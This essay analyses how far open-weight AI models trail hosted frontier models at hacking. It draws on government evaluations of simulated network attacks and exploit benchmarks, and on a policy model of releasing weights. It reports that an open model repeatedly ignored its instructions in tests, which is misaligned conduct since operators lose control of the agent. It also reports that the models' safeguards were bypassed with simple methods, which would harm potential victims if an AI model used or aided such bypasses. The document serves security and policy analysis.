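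The second test was an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, starting from a foothold inside the network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even then. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks. In AISI's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

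The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. If the job was easy enough for V4-Pro, an attacker could therefore try it on about 45 targets for the price of trying Opus 4.5 on one.

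AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The network had no defenders or security tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so real companies should be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, as a patient attacker might. AISI also couldn't tell from the study whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

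### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best hosted models completed it six and seven times.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, the leading American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, an average of 20 times, while Kimi K3 never achieved it. The institutes did not estimate this gap in months, and they rated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone because the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run.

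The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at exploits because of its training data. A US official had accused Moonshot of training the model on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so those answers would have included plenty of programming but little about exploits. If this explanation is right, strict safeguards on hosted models also lengthen the capability gap. But it is speculation about one model, and the next two Chinese releases were much better at exploits.

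Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model had become better at finding flaws than the company had planned, and that Z.ai wanted to strengthen its protections before releasing the weights. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 but still well below the 76.2% that the leading American models had averaged in July. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models may therefore have caught up at finding flaws while remaining far behind at exploiting them.

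The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which should worry defenders who want to use it as an agent.

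In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open-weight Kimi had caught up with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. AISI tested both on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. On the first network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest network, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed.

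Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because a score of two or three out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 10% to over 50%. But the results put them in the same class. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success.

### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI reached a slightly longer estimate in October, described in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many hacking tests into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best hosted models of October scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

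| Measurement | Open-weight model | Hosted models with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October, combined score | GLM-5.3 (August) | GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |
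| AISI, December, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |

Part of the difference comes from the end date each group uses. Epoch counted back from October, when it did the analysis, but Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in August. Counting from release to release, as AISI does, gives four to six months. AISI's method is better for a defender who wants to know how long it will take attackers to get the abilities of today's hosted models. Epoch's method measures how old attackers' tools are at a given moment, and that age keeps growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

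The measured gap also depends on which skills are tested. Epoch AI built its hacking score from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits, the skill in which open-weight models have been weakest. Epoch AI found a smaller gap in general ability, averaging four months from January to May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December. A security team should not use these general figures as its deadline.

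The essay *How far behind are open models?* identifies several biases in estimates of the gap between open-weight and hosted models. The gap looks almost half as long on public tests as on private ones. Testers often run open-weight models through third parties, which may serve degraded versions and so make the gap look longer. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a slightly lucky run, and if testers run more hosted models than open ones, most of these lucky runs will come from hosted models, which can also make the gap look longer.

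How large a difference in ability a gap in months represents also depends on how fast models are improving. The Decoder reports that AISI first estimated that hacking ability doubled about every eight months, and later every 4.7 months. With a gap of five months, the best hosted models would be about 1.5 times as capable as the open ones at the slower rate and about 2.1 times at the faster one. If improvement speeds up, attackers can therefore fall further behind in ability even when the gap in months stays the same.

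### What happens to safeguards after release

The open-weight models' safeguards did very little to stop evaluators. V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks in July, but AISI easily got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it.

Z.ai's two-week delay doesn't seem to have made GLM-5.3 much safer. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI and CAISI found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models.

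Better refusals would not have solved the problem. CAISI points out that people who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well they resist jailbreaks. The developer cannot ban these users or patch their copies of the model.

Researchers have not yet built a safeguard that reliably survives modification by someone with the model's weights. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk. Making refusals harder to train away may only slow attackers, and filtering training data remains unproven as a way to keep models from learning hacking skills.

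The size of the model files holds some attackers back. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so running it takes at least 11 H200 processors, which in practice means two servers of eight. At $3 per processor per hour, that costs $48 an hour, which would deter an amateur but not a ransomware gang. GLM-5.3 can run in as little as 217 gigabytes, which would fit on two H200s at $6 an hour. Attackers can avoid renting hardware by using a third party's API, but the company running it might notice the misuse, as with an API-only model.

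### What defenders can do with the time

A few months' difference in the gap matters because repairs are slow. Maintainers who fix 20 flaws a week need 25 weeks to repair 500. They would finish in time if the gap were seven months, the high end of AISI's estimate, but not if it were four months, the low end.

Fasano and colleagues say the head start from Project Glasswing led to the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That is a substantial benefit, though the figure does not measure how many were repaired.

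Software makers often publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can use it to identify the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports an offline test in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, without human help and for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have let someone steal files from a user who visited a malicious page. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the method didn't work on Chrome, though better instructions or a stronger model might change that. Software makers may now gain more from shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it than from finding another flaw.

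Few defenders can use the whole gap. The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview from April, but an organisation that Anthropic admitted to its expanded programme on 6 October had less than eight weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public. Defenders without verified access got no head start from the restricted models.

The measured gap also overstates the advantage of hosted models for anyone who is not vetted. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capability, but the public versions refuse most advanced requests. For some jobs, an open-weight model that is five months behind but always answers is already more useful than a hosted one that refuses, both for unvetted defenders and for attackers who can't find a jailbreak.

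### A model of who gets delayed

These considerations pull in opposite directions, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts them into a mathematical model. A developer has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and can choose between four policies:

- It can offer only controlled, hosted access.
- It can give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later.
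- It can publish the weights immediately, with safeguards.
- It can publish them immediately with few restrictions.

Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders spread over many organisations. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for substitutes, such as a rival's release or a copy trained on a hosted model's answers. Attackers might also steal the weights. Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at rate λ_S and defenders at rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D. Commey's starting values, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

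The first result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if λ_S is greater than λ_D. In that case, a policy meant to slow these attackers delays defenders more.

The second result is a formula for how much a release adds to a group's capability. If a model is withheld for t years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). Immediate release would have added q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that date, where q is the model's usefulness to the group. With Commey's starting values, after one year this is 39% of q for sophisticated attackers, 50% for defenders, and nearly all of q for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model.

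So even when λ_S is greater than λ_D, release may do more harm than good. The net effect also depends on how much damage opportunists do, how much protection defenders build with the model, and how much harm results from being unable to recall it. Default safeguards can discourage opportunists who never bother to remove them, but they also hinder defenders. In Commey's full simulation, each of the four policies is best for some set of values, and how often each is best depends heavily on the range of values tried. Developers can't use the simulation to choose a policy until somebody measures those values.

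Suppose the average wait for a substitute is five months, so λ is 2.4 a year. After two months, 67% of a group would still lack a substitute, but after a year only 9% would. Withholding a model for a year would then matter a lot in the first few months but achieve little in the later ones.

The model also makes clear why early access has to come with fast repairs. Selected defenders gain a head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need 1/μ years on average and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of this is

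μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With a six-month window and Commey's value for λ_S, defenders who need six months on average succeed about 52% of the time, while those who need one month succeed about 93% of the time. Speeding up repairs may therefore help more than lengthening the window.

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently. That assumption fits theft, but not the route that mattered most in 2026, when Z.ai and Moonshot published weights that everyone could download on the same day. Such a release gives attackers an advantage only if they had already got a substitute by another route, or if they put the new model to use faster than defenders do.

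### Lambert's second thoughts

Ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, as Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. But a gap of a few months still gives governments and companies some of the time they need to secure their systems. Some people think the gap is already too short to be worth defending. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems.

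Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, went further in early autumn, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had become public in April. Lambert thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. As evidence, Lambert cited GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos and which had been available for over a month without much visible effect.

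A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people in the industry called Black October, then affected widely used software, including GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it". Lambert now thinks "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software, and gives more credit to those who warned of instability without predicting disaster. Lambert still holds that finding an exploit is only one of several steps towards doing harm, and that people are good at patching urgent problems.

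October's disclosures are ambiguous evidence. Defenders often find disclosed flaws before attackers do, so a surge in disclosures may mean that defenders' head start is working. Lambert interprets reports of overstretched incident responders the same way. The disclosures also don't show how many of the flaws were found with an open-weight model, or how many led to attacks.

Lambert's original test was also weaker than it looked. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale. According to AISI, the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on its networks was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out only in November. A quiet September therefore couldn't show what effect an open-weight Mythos would have had in April, when defenders had also had five months less to prepare.

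The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain hosted models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models in 2027 to match the best hosted models of late 2026, Martin reports. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's abilities in September, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April if the gap is four to seven months. That model would be a harder test of Lambert's argument, because Astra can complete the attack that neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could.
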